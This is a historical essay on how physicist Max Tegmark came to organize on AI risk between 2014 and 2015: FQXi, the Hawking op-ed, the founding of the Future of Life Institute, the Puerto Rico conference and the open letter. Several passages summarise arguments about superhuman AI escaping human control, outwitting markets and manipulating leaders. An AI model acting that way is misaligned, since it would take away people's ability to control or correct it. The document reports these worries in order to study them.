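# Max Tegmark's move from cosmology to organizing on AI risk, 2014 to 2015

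## Tegmark's career and the study of AI risk before 2014

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became known for his work in cosmology. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and co-wrote an op-ed with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2015 FLI gathered AI researchers for a closed meeting in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Until then, most AI researchers had avoided the debate about where their field might lead in the long run. Tegmark, who had never published on machine learning, was one of the people who drew them into it.

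### The cosmologist

Tegmark's early career followed a normal academic path. According to his MIT faculty biography, *Max Tegmark*, he left Stockholm in 1990 with degrees in economics and physics and earned a doctorate at Berkeley in 1994. He then worked in Munich and Princeton, received tenure at the University of Pennsylvania in 2003, and moved to MIT the next year.

He specialized in precision cosmology, which uses measurements to narrow down the few numbers that describe the universe, such as how fast it expands and how much matter it holds. The most important data come from the cosmic microwave background and from galaxy surveys. The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation that has crossed space since the universe was about 380,000 years old, and its slight variations across the sky reflect what the young universe contained. Galaxy surveys map how matter has clumped together since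 then. Tegmark developed statistical tools for extracting the numbers from both kinds of data, and applied them to data from satellites such as WMAP and from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Scientific American's profile *Max Tegmark* credits him with more than 200 technical papers. His work with the Sloan team on galaxy clustering shared first place in the journal Science's "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003.

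*Cosmic Complementarity*, a 1998 paper by Eisenstein, Hu and Tegmark, is a fair example of the style. It proposed using a fixed length from the early universe as a "standard ruler", an object whose true size is known in advance. Before atoms formed, pressure waves ran through the hot plasma of the early universe much as sound runs through air. The waves stopped when the plasma cooled and atoms formed. Cosmologists can calculate how far they had travelled from the microwave background. The same length appears in the map of galaxies, because pairs of galaxies are that far apart slightly more often than they would be by chance.

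A galaxy survey measures how fast galaxies recede, so the ruler appears as a difference in speed, Δv. For nearby galaxies Δv = H₀ × r, where r is the length of the ruler and H₀ is the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion. The microwave background gives r and the survey gives Δv, so together they give H₀. The microwave background also gives the product of the matter density and H₀ squared, so knowing H₀ gives the matter density too. The three physicists estimated that upcoming data would determine both numbers to within 5%, about ten times better than the microwave background alone. Cosmologists call the ripples baryon acoustic oscillations, and the method is now a standard tool.

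Tegmark also did far more speculative work. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) he proposed that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure, a much stronger claim than the usual view that mathematics describes it. His book *Our Mathematical Universe*, published in January 2014, presents the idea to a general audience and ends by discussing the risks facing humanity. A review essay on the book, *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), describes its four levels of "multiverse", each building on the one before: regions of space too distant to see, regions with different physical constants, the parallel branches of quantum mechanics, and a fourth level on which every mathematical structure exists.

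The reviewer admired the writing and carefully separated the book's established physics from its "controversial possibilities". Others were harsher, including the mathematician Edward Frenkel, whose New York Times review classed the hypothesis as "science fiction and mysticism". Tegmark's nickname was "Mad Max". So he entered the AI debate with a solid technical record, a popular audience, and a reputation for ideas that some of his colleagues did not consider science.

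### Disarmament and the Foundational Questions Institute

Tegmark was interested in catastrophe before he was interested in AI. As a high school student in Stockholm in the 1980s, he volunteered for the Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society, campaigning for nuclear disarmament. He returned to the subject as an established scientist in *Accidental Nuclear War*, a short essay for the website Edge. Tegmark (2009) estimated the chance of an accidental war between two superpowers within his lifetime at about 30%, roughly the same as his chance of getting cancer.

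Tegmark argued that false alarms keep happening and that, although safeguards catch nearly all of them, a small yearly risk adds up. His example was January 1995, when by his account Boris Yeltsin came within minutes of ordering a nuclear strike because of a Norwegian research rocket. Tegmark was 41 when he wrote the essay, and a 30% risk spread over another forty years comes to a little under 1% a year. He gave no calculation for the 30%, so it is best read as a considered guess. He complained that society spends far less on preventing nuclear war than on fighting cancer. By 2013 his worry had become more general. In *Life As We Know It*, another Edge essay, Tegmark (2013) compared Earth to a spaceship with limited supplies and argued that its passengers are too complacent about losing it.

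Tegmark also had experience running an organization. In 2005 he and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on questions in physics and cosmology that ordinary funding agencies tend to find too speculative. The John Templeton Foundation gave $6.2 million to start it. The gift was delicate because Templeton was interested in reconciling science with religion. Tegmark insisted that the money came with "no strings attached", and the physicist Sean Carroll, a critic of the foundation, accepted that the institute was independent.

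FQXi chooses a theme, such as the nature of time in 2010 or the physics of information in 2013, and then invites proposals. Since 2006 it has made 234 grants worth $27 million in total. It also runs essay contests with cash prizes and holds conferences in attractive locations. FLI's work in 2015 was similar in most respects, with a private donor, an unfashionable subject, a residential meeting and a call for proposals. Two of FLI's founders had also founded FQXi.

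FQXi's program was moving toward FLI's concerns in the months before FLI existed. In January 2014, about a year before the AI meeting in San Juan, FQXi held a conference on the physics of information on the Puerto Rican island of Vieques. The schedule included an evening panel on how "big-picture science thinking" could help society. Tegmark moderated it, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who would soon co-found FLI, was a panelist. A month later FQXi was running an essay contest called "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?" Anders Sandberg, who worked at an Oxford institute that studied threats to humanity, forwarded the announcement to a futurist mailing list (Sandberg, 2014, *Essay contest*). Neither the panel's title nor the contest's mentions AI, so they are evidence only of a growing interest in humanity's future and of useful acquaintances.

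Tegmark knew others through physics, and in 2006 he wrote a paper on the constants of nature with Aguirre, Martin Rees and Frank Wilczek. Within eight years Rees had co-founded a centre on existential risk at Cambridge, Wilczek had signed the op-ed, and Aguirre had helped start FLI.

### Who studied AI risk, and who did not

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how an intelligence explosion could lead from one to the other. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Most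 of the dispute is about how quickly improvements become harder to make. The process accelerates if each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, but stalls if the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The second part of the definition matters for AI because it covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

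At the start of 2014 only a few small organizations worked on such questions:

- The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005, was part of the philosophy faculty. AI was one of its subjects, alongside engineered pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did not appear until the summer of 2014.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under the name Singularity Institute, worked outside the universities on the mathematics of giving a very capable machine safe goals.
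- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dated from 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, Rees (an astronomer) and Tallinn.

The people on this list were mostly philosophers, mathematicians and physicists, and few of them built AI systems for a living. Tegmark already had ties to this community. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted an undated talk he gave about securing humanity's survival on its website. The institute introduced him as a representative of MIT and FQXi, which suggests that he gave the talk before FLI existed.

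AI researchers had examined AI risk once as a profession. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. After months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

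Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with these fears suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Two other groups took up nearer-term problems: privacy, malicious software that learns about its victims, legal liability when an autonomous system does costly damage, and machines that feign emotion.

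The panelists nevertheless agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate its likelihood. FLI's letter would ask for fairly similar research six years later, but with more urgency. The panel's report was an interim summary by the two chairs and did not record how many panelists held each view. It is good evidence of the mood among the field's leading figures and weaker evidence of what everyone else thought.

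The report suggests some reasons why the panel kept its distance from talk of catastrophe. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, whereas AI had made steady progress that its own practitioners called somewhat disappointing after decades of high hopes. Superintelligence did not look like a pressing problem to people struggling to make a robot recognize a chair. The panel also associated talk of catastrophe with novelists, film-makers and futurists, and saw it as the pessimistic counterpart of Ray Kurzweil's utopian singularity. Both seemed to frighten the public and distract from work that people could do.

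Selman later put the point about outsiders more bluntly in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides on FLI's website. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work, thanks largely to deep learning (neural networks with many layers, trained on large amounts of data). Systems that could see and hear could now make use of decades of older work on planning and reasoning. The advance surprised the many researchers who had given up on neural networks. Commercial investment had also reached a scale new to the field.

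Selman cited no survey for the "good fraction", and his audience already cared about the question. But he had co-chaired the skeptical panel, so his account of the change is more credible than one from someone who had warned of the risk all along. If he is right, Tegmark and his colleagues began organizing when opinion within AI was already shifting for reasons unrelated to them.

### When Tegmark's own research changed

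Tegmark had some earlier experience with computing and the study of minds. As a teenager, he wrote a word processor in machine code with a friend, and they sold it. In 2000 he published a calculation of how long delicate quantum states could survive in the brain's neurons, and found the time far too short for Roger Penrose's theory that consciousness depends on them. The calculation removed one possible reason for thinking that ordinary computers could never match a brain, but it did not address how to build AI or what AI might do.

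The page *Max Tegmark* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists nothing after the brain papers until September 2014, when he posted "Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge", a solo essay on the goals of advanced AI. The research priorities document that accompanied the open letter follows in 2015, with Stuart Russell and Daniel Dewey as co-authors. The first machine-learning papers on the list date from 2016, both written with Henry Lin. One, from June, is on patterns in natural language, and the other, from August, is "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?" The second paper argues that neural networks succeed with far fewer adjustable parameters than they would need to represent an arbitrary function because the functions people care about tend to have simple features familiar from physics, such as symmetry and locality, which small networks can exploit.

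The bibliography omits most of Tegmark's physics papers, so it doesn't show when he wound down his work in cosmology. His own statements are consistent with it and date the change. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark*, he said his MIT research had shifted to machine learning almost five years earlier, and recalled polite colleagues wondering whether he had lost his mind. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, also date the shift to about 2016. He therefore began organizing on AI risk roughly two years before his research changed. In 2014 he had no machine-learning results to defend and no standing in the field to lend to the cause, and he needed people who had both.

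Tegmark is also the main witness to much of the story, and he can get dates wrong. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he traced both the founding of FLI and the Puerto Rico conference to a New Year's resolution of 1 January 2015, but by then FLI was months old and the conference was a day away. Documents from 2014 and 2015 are more reliable for the order of events. However, FLI wrote many of them, and they record what people were willing to sign or publish, which is weak evidence of what had persuaded them.

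## What Tegmark wrote in 2014 and the reasons he gave

In the first half of 2014 Tegmark published two short articles on the risks of AI. "Humanity in Jeopardy" appeared in The Huffington Post on 13 January, the month his book *Our Mathematical Universe* came out. His op-ed with Hawking, Russell and Wilczek followed in April. Both were for general readers and contained no new research. They are useful evidence of his reasons because they appeared before the success of the Puerto Rico conference could influence how he explained them.

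### The January article and the book

The title refers to *Jeopardy!*, the American quiz show that a computer won in 2011. Most of the text was a year old. Tegmark had made the same case, largely in the same sentences, in his 2013 essay for Edge. The argument has five steps:

1. A human brain is a collection of particles that obey the laws of physics.
2. No physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a brain does, so superhuman intelligence is possible.
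3. Machines with superhuman intelligence could rapidly design even better machines, as I. J. Good had pointed out in 1965.
4. Whoever or whatever controlled this technology would quickly become the richest and most powerful force in the world. It could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. It might solve most problems, even mortality, or destroy everything people care about.
5. Society largely ignores the question, and should spend far more on studying it.

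The first two steps draw on Tegmark's physics and are hard to dispute for anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on what a brain computes. But they establish very little, because physics also permits fusion power plants, which Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, his later book on AI, gave as an example of a technology that people had wrongly expected to have by now. On timing, he noted that many experts were skeptical while Ray Kurzweil expected superhuman AI by 2030, and he did not choose between these views.

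Tegmark was less cautious about the third step. He called it "quite clear" that the effects would be explosive if superhuman AI arrived, but gave no reason beyond Good's. Nobody had measured how quickly improvements become harder to make, and the 2009 AAAI panel had doubted this step.

Tegmark wrote more about the fourth in his 2013 essay, where he asked whether people would see advanced machines as their descendants or their conquerors. Parents are usually proud of a child who is smarter than they are and achieves what they only dreamed of, but not if the child becomes a mass murderer. He thought the answer would depend on whether the machines kept humanity's most cherished goals and whether the change was gradual or abrupt. So he did not consider it bad in itself for machines to succeed people.

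Tegmark later wrote that he had decided to "sneak" the chapter on risk into *Our Mathematical Universe* because he feared that the power of technology was growing faster than the wisdom with which people manage it. In *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, an interview about the book with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said he liked to ask why more people have heard of Justin Bieber than of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who prevented a nuclear attack during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The example fits the way he had come to AI, as another neglected danger after nuclear war, though fame is a poor measure of how much a society spends on its safety.

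### One percent of GDP

Tegmark wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, a reasonable precaution would be to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. By "singularity" he meant an intelligence explosion. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis puts US GDP in 2014 at about $17.5 trillion, so 1% would have been roughly $175 billion a year.

Tegmark estimated in the 2013 essay that humanity devoted less than a millionth of its resources to a list of dangers ranging from asteroids to overheating. That estimate is far too low if "overheating" includes climate change, because the world was already spending much more than that on renewable energy. It may be about right for AI risk alone, in which case he was asking for at least a ten-thousandfold increase.

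The matching percentages make the rule memorable but don't justify it. A 1% chance of rain is no reason to spend 1% of one's income on umbrellas. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how large the loss would be and how much the spending would reduce the chance of it. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, L the size of the loss, and r the fraction by which the spending cuts the probability, the spending is worth up to p × r × L.

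Suppose p is 1%, the loss equals 100 years of GDP, and the spending cuts the risk by a tenth. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or one year's GDP. Cutting it by a tenth saves a tenth of a year's GDP, which is enough to pay for spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years. On these numbers, Tegmark's rule is about right for a ten-year program. If the spending had to continue for forty years, it would cost four times what it saved.

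The result depends heavily on r, and nobody had a good estimate of r in 2014. If $175 billion a year cut the risk by only a hundredth, the saving would cover only one year of that spending. The first few million dollars would probably have achieved much more per dollar than the last hundred billion, since so few people worked on the problem. Tegmark's 1% for p was also the chance of any singularity, including one that cures diseases and opens up space. If only half of the possible outcomes are bad, the ten years fall to five.

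A larger L, by contrast, increases the savings. Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and someone who counts them may put the loss at 10,000 years of GDP or more. Cutting a 1% risk by a thousandth would then save as much as in the first example. Much of the case for working on existential risk rests on this reasoning. Critics reply that a large enough loss can justify spending on almost any unlikely danger.

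The calculation therefore gives good reason to spend much more than almost nothing, but no particular reason to choose 1%. Tegmark left the figure out of the op-ed, and in *Life 3.0* he defended only a "modest investment" in AI safety research, which he compared to insuring a house against fire.

### The op-ed

*Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, a 2014 op-ed in The Huffington Post, begins with the then-new film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind ends up running on a computer. In it, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, perhaps humanity's worst ever. They cited self-driving cars, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as signs of rapid progress, and described an "IT arms race" driven by unprecedented investment.

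In the near term, they wrote, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets, and the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and great disruption to the economy, a point they credited to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In the long term, machines might improve themselves until they could outwit financial markets, researchers and political leaders, and develop weapons that people could not understand.

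One sentence connects the three: the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. A treaty can restrain a government that controls its weapons, but machines that no government controls call for technical research because a treaty can't restrain them.

The division by time is too simple, however, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would still leave the question of who the owner should be. Tegmark made this point himself in Scientific American's 2015 interview, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He imagined a person or company that built the first superhuman AI, grew rich from it, and gained huge power over humanity without anyone having voted for it.

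The op-ed also doesn't explain why control should be difficult, the thing a skeptical reader would most want to know. Tegmark had touched on the reason in 2013, when he wrote about machines keeping human goals. He took it up again in September 2014 in his essay on "friendly" AI, where he argued that it is very hard to define a good final goal for a machine in terms of physics. By 2015 he had two simple illustrations, which he gave to Scientific American. A powerful system could do harm without malice, just as someone in charge of a hydroelectric plant will flood an anthill without hating ants, because the ants' goals don't matter to the project. It could also do harm by obeying instructions literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for and then his food turned to gold.

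The four authors wrote that if a superior alien civilization sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, people would not reply "call us when you get here" and leave the lights on. Yet this, they wrote, was more or less what was happening with AI.

The analogy works well against the objection that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about, since a long warning is a reason to start preparing. But the aliens have announced that they are coming, whereas skeptics disputed whether superhuman AI would arrive within decades. The analogy also understates the case for research, because people design AI systems but have no say in what aliens are like.

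### How the op-ed came about

Tegmark gave the only detailed account of the drafting three years later, in *Life 3.0*. Wilczek, his colleague in the MIT physics department, proposed an op-ed on 15 March 2014, at FLI's first brainstorming meeting. Tegmark recruited Hawking, whom he knew through physics, and Russell, whom he had never met. The op-ed went through many edits, but The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down, so Tegmark's group posted it on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, then emailed to say she would put it at the top of the front page.

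Tegmark recruited Russell, who joined three physicists as the op-ed's only AI researcher, before the two had met. They first met in a Paris café that June, about two months after publication. According to Tegmark, Russell said there that progress in the field had convinced him that AGI was a real possibility this century. Russell thought the safety questions were hard enough that research should begin at once if the answers were to be ready in time. This argument for urgency is more specific than any in the op-ed.

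The Huffington Post version of *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* refers to *Transcendence* opening "this weekend", and the film opened in the United States on Friday, 18 April. A blog had reposted the article by Tuesday, 22 April, so it appeared on or about the weekend of 18 to 20 April. That leaves about five weeks for drafting, edits and all the rejections, which is quick but plausible for an op-ed tied to a film's release. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published a lightly edited version, *Stephen Hawking*, in The Independent on 1 May.

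The text lists four nonprofit institutes, including FLI, as exceptions to the general lack of serious research. The Huffington Post's author notes, which survive in a copy of the op-ed by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), describe Tegmark as an MIT physics professor who wrote *Our Mathematical Universe*. Neither these notes nor those in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* mention that he had just co-founded FLI.

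The other three also had ties to FLI. Hawking and Russell were on its advisory board by about the time of its public launch in late May, and probably by the time the op-ed appeared. Wilczek had been at the March meeting, and spoke at the launch, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, is another of the four institutes on the list. In a notice on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website, Moss (2014) named Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board.

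None of this was secret, and CSER advertised the op-ed as the work of its own advisors, but an ordinary newspaper reader would have taken the list for a neutral one. Including FLI was also generous, because in April the institute had plans but no research to show. It had held its first meeting about five weeks earlier, and its founders did not celebrate its incorporation until 23 May.

### How much of "Hawking's warning" was Tegmark's

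The Independent's headline gave Hawking's name, followed by a quoted sentence about *Transcendence* that does not appear in the article. Much of the press also treated the op-ed as a warning from Hawking. A comparison with Tegmark's 2013 essay suggests that a good part of the wording began with Tegmark. "Humanity in Jeopardy" had already repeated the shared passages almost unchanged in January 2014.

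| Point | Tegmark, 2013 | *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | "no physical law precluding particles from being arranged" in better ways | "no physical law precluding particles from being organized" in better ways |
| Self-improvement | the effects "will be explosive" | "An explosive transition is possible" |
| Markets | "outsmarting all financial markets" | "outsmarting financial markets" |
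| Leaders | "out-manipulating all human leaders" | "out-manipulating human leaders" |
| Remedy | at least 1% of GDP | no figure |

The two texts overlap too closely for it to be a coincidence, and all the changes make the claims more cautious. Something Tegmark had called "quite clear" became possible, and "all" disappeared from the phrases about markets, researchers and leaders. Machines that could "rapidly" design better ones now did so "repeatedly", which leaves the speed open. Somebody softened Tegmark's claims so that all four could sign them. Russell is an obvious candidate because he had the most expertise in AI and the most to lose among his colleagues, but no drafts are available to confirm this.

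The alien message, the sections on weapons and jobs, and the two most quotable sentences have no counterpart in the 2013 essay. Those two sentences call success in creating AI the biggest event in human history and add that it might also be the last. Any of the four could have written any of these parts. The long-term argument was Tegmark's, built on ideas from Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, but the lines that made the op-ed famous may not have been his. Hawking's signature is good evidence that he agreed with the op-ed, whoever wrote the words.

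In 2015 Scientific American reported that Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all spoken out in response to an initiative of Tegmark's. By Tegmark's own account, this is wrong about Musk. Tegmark wrote that Musk came to FLI's attention in August 2014 by tweeting about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and that he contacted Musk afterward.

### The motives he recalled later

At the end of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark told a more personal story. He wrote that he had worried about technology outrunning wisdom since he learned about the nuclear arms race at fourteen. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything without seriously considering what he could do about it himself. During his book tour that January, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, discussed starting a nonprofit. In his 2022 interview he gave the date as 1 January 2015, but 2014 fits the other dates in the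 story.

The tour took him to London at the end of the month. He visited DeepMind, an AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million, and seeing so many talented people trying to "solve intelligence" gave him a "visceral feeling" that they might succeed. Two days later he went to the Science Museum. Walking past locomotives, early computers and exhibits on the brain, he thought about how people had gradually discovered that their bodies and then their minds were machines, while building machines to outperform both. He wondered whether humanity was making itself obsolete, and cried in the pedestrian tunnel on the way to the Underground.

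The order of events in the same chapter shows that Tegmark was already organizing on AI risk before the museum visit. Anthony Aguirre had agreed on 22 January to join the new organization, and Jaan Tallinn had offered up to $100,000 a year the evening before the visit. "Humanity in Jeopardy" was also already in print. Tegmark claimed only that the visit strengthened his resolve.

What Tegmark wrote at the time supports the older motives well. He expressed concern about nuclear war in the 2009 essay, and he complained about complacency in the 2013 essay, the January article and the title of the op-ed. His writing also supports the DeepMind visit as a motive, but less firmly. The 2013 essay does not discuss commercial investment, whereas the op-ed, written after the visit, discusses it prominently. That may reflect what he saw in London or just the news of the Google purchase, which his co-authors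 would also have read. The only evidence for the resolution and the tears is his own account, though the resolution matches his behavior. He asked society to act in the January article, and within weeks he was founding an institute.

Hindsight may have changed Tegmark's account of the strategy more than his account of the motives. In 2017 he described FLI's aim for 2014 as moving the conversation "from worrying to working", away from arguments about how worried to be and toward research projects that could start at once. His writing from early 2014 does not fit this well. He ended the essay he reused for the January article by complaining that people were not worried, and the op-ed was meant to alarm the public about complacency. Its only request was that everyone ask what they could do to improve the odds, and it named no research problems.

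## The Future of Life Institute, the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Nine months after the op-ed, FLI had a list of research problems, the support of many leading AI researchers, and $10 million. Its own records show fairly clearly how it obtained these, but are least clear about who wrote the open letter and when.

### The founding

About thirty people came to FLI's first meeting, at Tegmark's house on 15 March 2014. By his account in *Life 3.0*, they agreed that their first major goal would be to make AI safety research mainstream, while also keeping an eye on biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Tegmark argued that such research had to come early because people learned to live with fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher and the seatbelt, but might not get a second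 chance with nuclear weapons or superhuman AI.

FLI had two other founders besides Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn. Meia Chita-Tegmark did research in developmental psychology at Boston University. Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, was the closest of the five to machine learning.

They launched FLI publicly on 24 May 2014 in an MIT lecture hall, where the actor Alan Alda moderated a panel of five. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), George Church spoke on synthetic biology, Ting Wu on personal genetics, Andrew McAfee on automation and inequality, Wilczek on near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn on long-term AI. AI got more of the evening than any other subject, but none of the speakers was an AI researcher. The mission statement that CSER quoted a week later is about "safeguarding life" in general and doesn't mention AI. The documents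 from that spring are therefore compatible with the goal Tegmark remembered, but a reader couldn't have inferred that goal from them.

### A meeting for people wary of the subject

FLI needed AI researchers to make AI safety research mainstream, but the 2009 AAAI panel had associated talk of catastrophe with novelists and futurists. The organizers therefore removed as many reasons as they could for researchers to stay away from the conference.

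The conference had an unalarming title, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It took place at a beach resort in San Juan in early January, and Tallinn paid for it, according to CSER (2015). The organizers invited no journalists and made the meeting public only after it was over. They adopted what they called Chatham House Rules, but theirs were stricter than the usual rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. FLI promised that nobody's talks or statements would be shared outside the meeting without permission, so professors could speculate about superintelligence without being reported in the press.

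The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organizing committee of eleven, nine from AI. Russell and Peter Norvig of Google had written the field's standard textbook. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind. Francesca Rossi was president of the field's main international conference organization, Murray Shanahan was a professor of robotics, and Horvitz and Selman had chaired the skeptical panel of 2009. The other two members were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Tegmark. No one came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or MIRI, which had studied AI risk longest. That was probably wise, since the invitation had to reassure people who didn't take those institutes seriously.

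### The programme

The conference ran from Friday evening, 2 January, to Monday lunchtime, with more than two hours on the beach after lunch on both full days. Saturday morning's talks gave an overview. Ryan Calo, a law professor, spoke on AI and the law, and Brynjolfsson spoke on economics. Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, discussed how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell discussed the long-term future. In the afternoon, McAfee, James Manyika of McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford spoke on how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting damage to the labor market.

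On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon discussed whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. The organizers asked everyone to wait until four o'clock to raise questions about what would happen after it arrived, including whether machines would have their own goals.

The four o'clock session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave the talks. Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge were among the panelists. They had to consider what an intelligence explosion would probably lead to, whether people could contain the resulting system, and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. Selman's slides on how AI researchers had changed their minds since 2009 very probably come from this session.

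The Monday morning session covered law and ethics. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist; Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons; and David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI, and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, joined the panel.

Discussion of the intelligence explosion took up three of the fifteen hours of scheduled sessions, after a day and a half of less contentious material, so a researcher who thought the idea was nonsense could still have found plenty to do at the conference.

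### Who came

About 80 people attended the conference, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), has 77 entries, and the caption of the group photograph has 79 names. Eleven of the people in the booklet worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and about twenty, or a quarter, worked for or had founded FLI, FHI, MIRI or CSER.

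The booklet and the caption both omit Norvig and Horvitz, who were on the organizing committee. They also omit Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, although Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever came. Mitchell and Selman attended, but Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, who had been on the 2009 panel with them, either stayed away or were not invited. The booklet lists nobody from Facebook, Microsoft or IBM, no serving government official, and nobody from a trade union or a civil-rights group. As far as the biographies show, nobody was based in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

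The Puerto Rico conference brought together many of the AI field's leaders and most of the people already working on AI risk. But everyone there had accepted an invitation to discuss the subject, so their agreement is poor evidence of what other AI researchers thought.

### The open letter

The letter is four paragraphs long. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that research so far had concentrated on making it more capable. They recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and added that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The letter doesn't contain the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and its strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls". This was milder than the op-ed, in which Tegmark and his co-authors had warned of perhaps the worst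 mistake in history.

The letter's mild wording made it easy to sign but limits what readers can infer from a signature. Someone who worried only about buggy self-driving cars could sign as readily as someone who feared human extinction.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the letter on 11 January 2015, in Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter's present page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015. FLI's website puts the same date on a press release from 1 July, so it is probably left over from moving old pages to a new site. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the same text on 11 January, so the wording has not changed.

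CSER counted over 70 signatures that day, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000. The letter had nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine printed it in its winter issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reports over 8,000 by February 2016. FLI's page now shows 11,251.

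### What came first, the letter or the consensus?

Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* that the letter codified a consensus that emerged at the meeting. Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who attended, also called it the product of the conference in Slate (Tilli, 2015). Other accounts give FLI a larger role. Galef (2015) described the letter as "FLI-organized" in *January 2015 Newsletter*, and an attendee's entry on FHI's website describes it as "circulated at the conference". Conn wrote that essentially everyone had signed by the end.

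If people signed before they flew home, a text existed by 5 January. These accounts are consistent with each other if FLI wrote a draft and passed it around, but they don't fit the idea that the wording came from the discussion, which is one way to read Tegmark's version.

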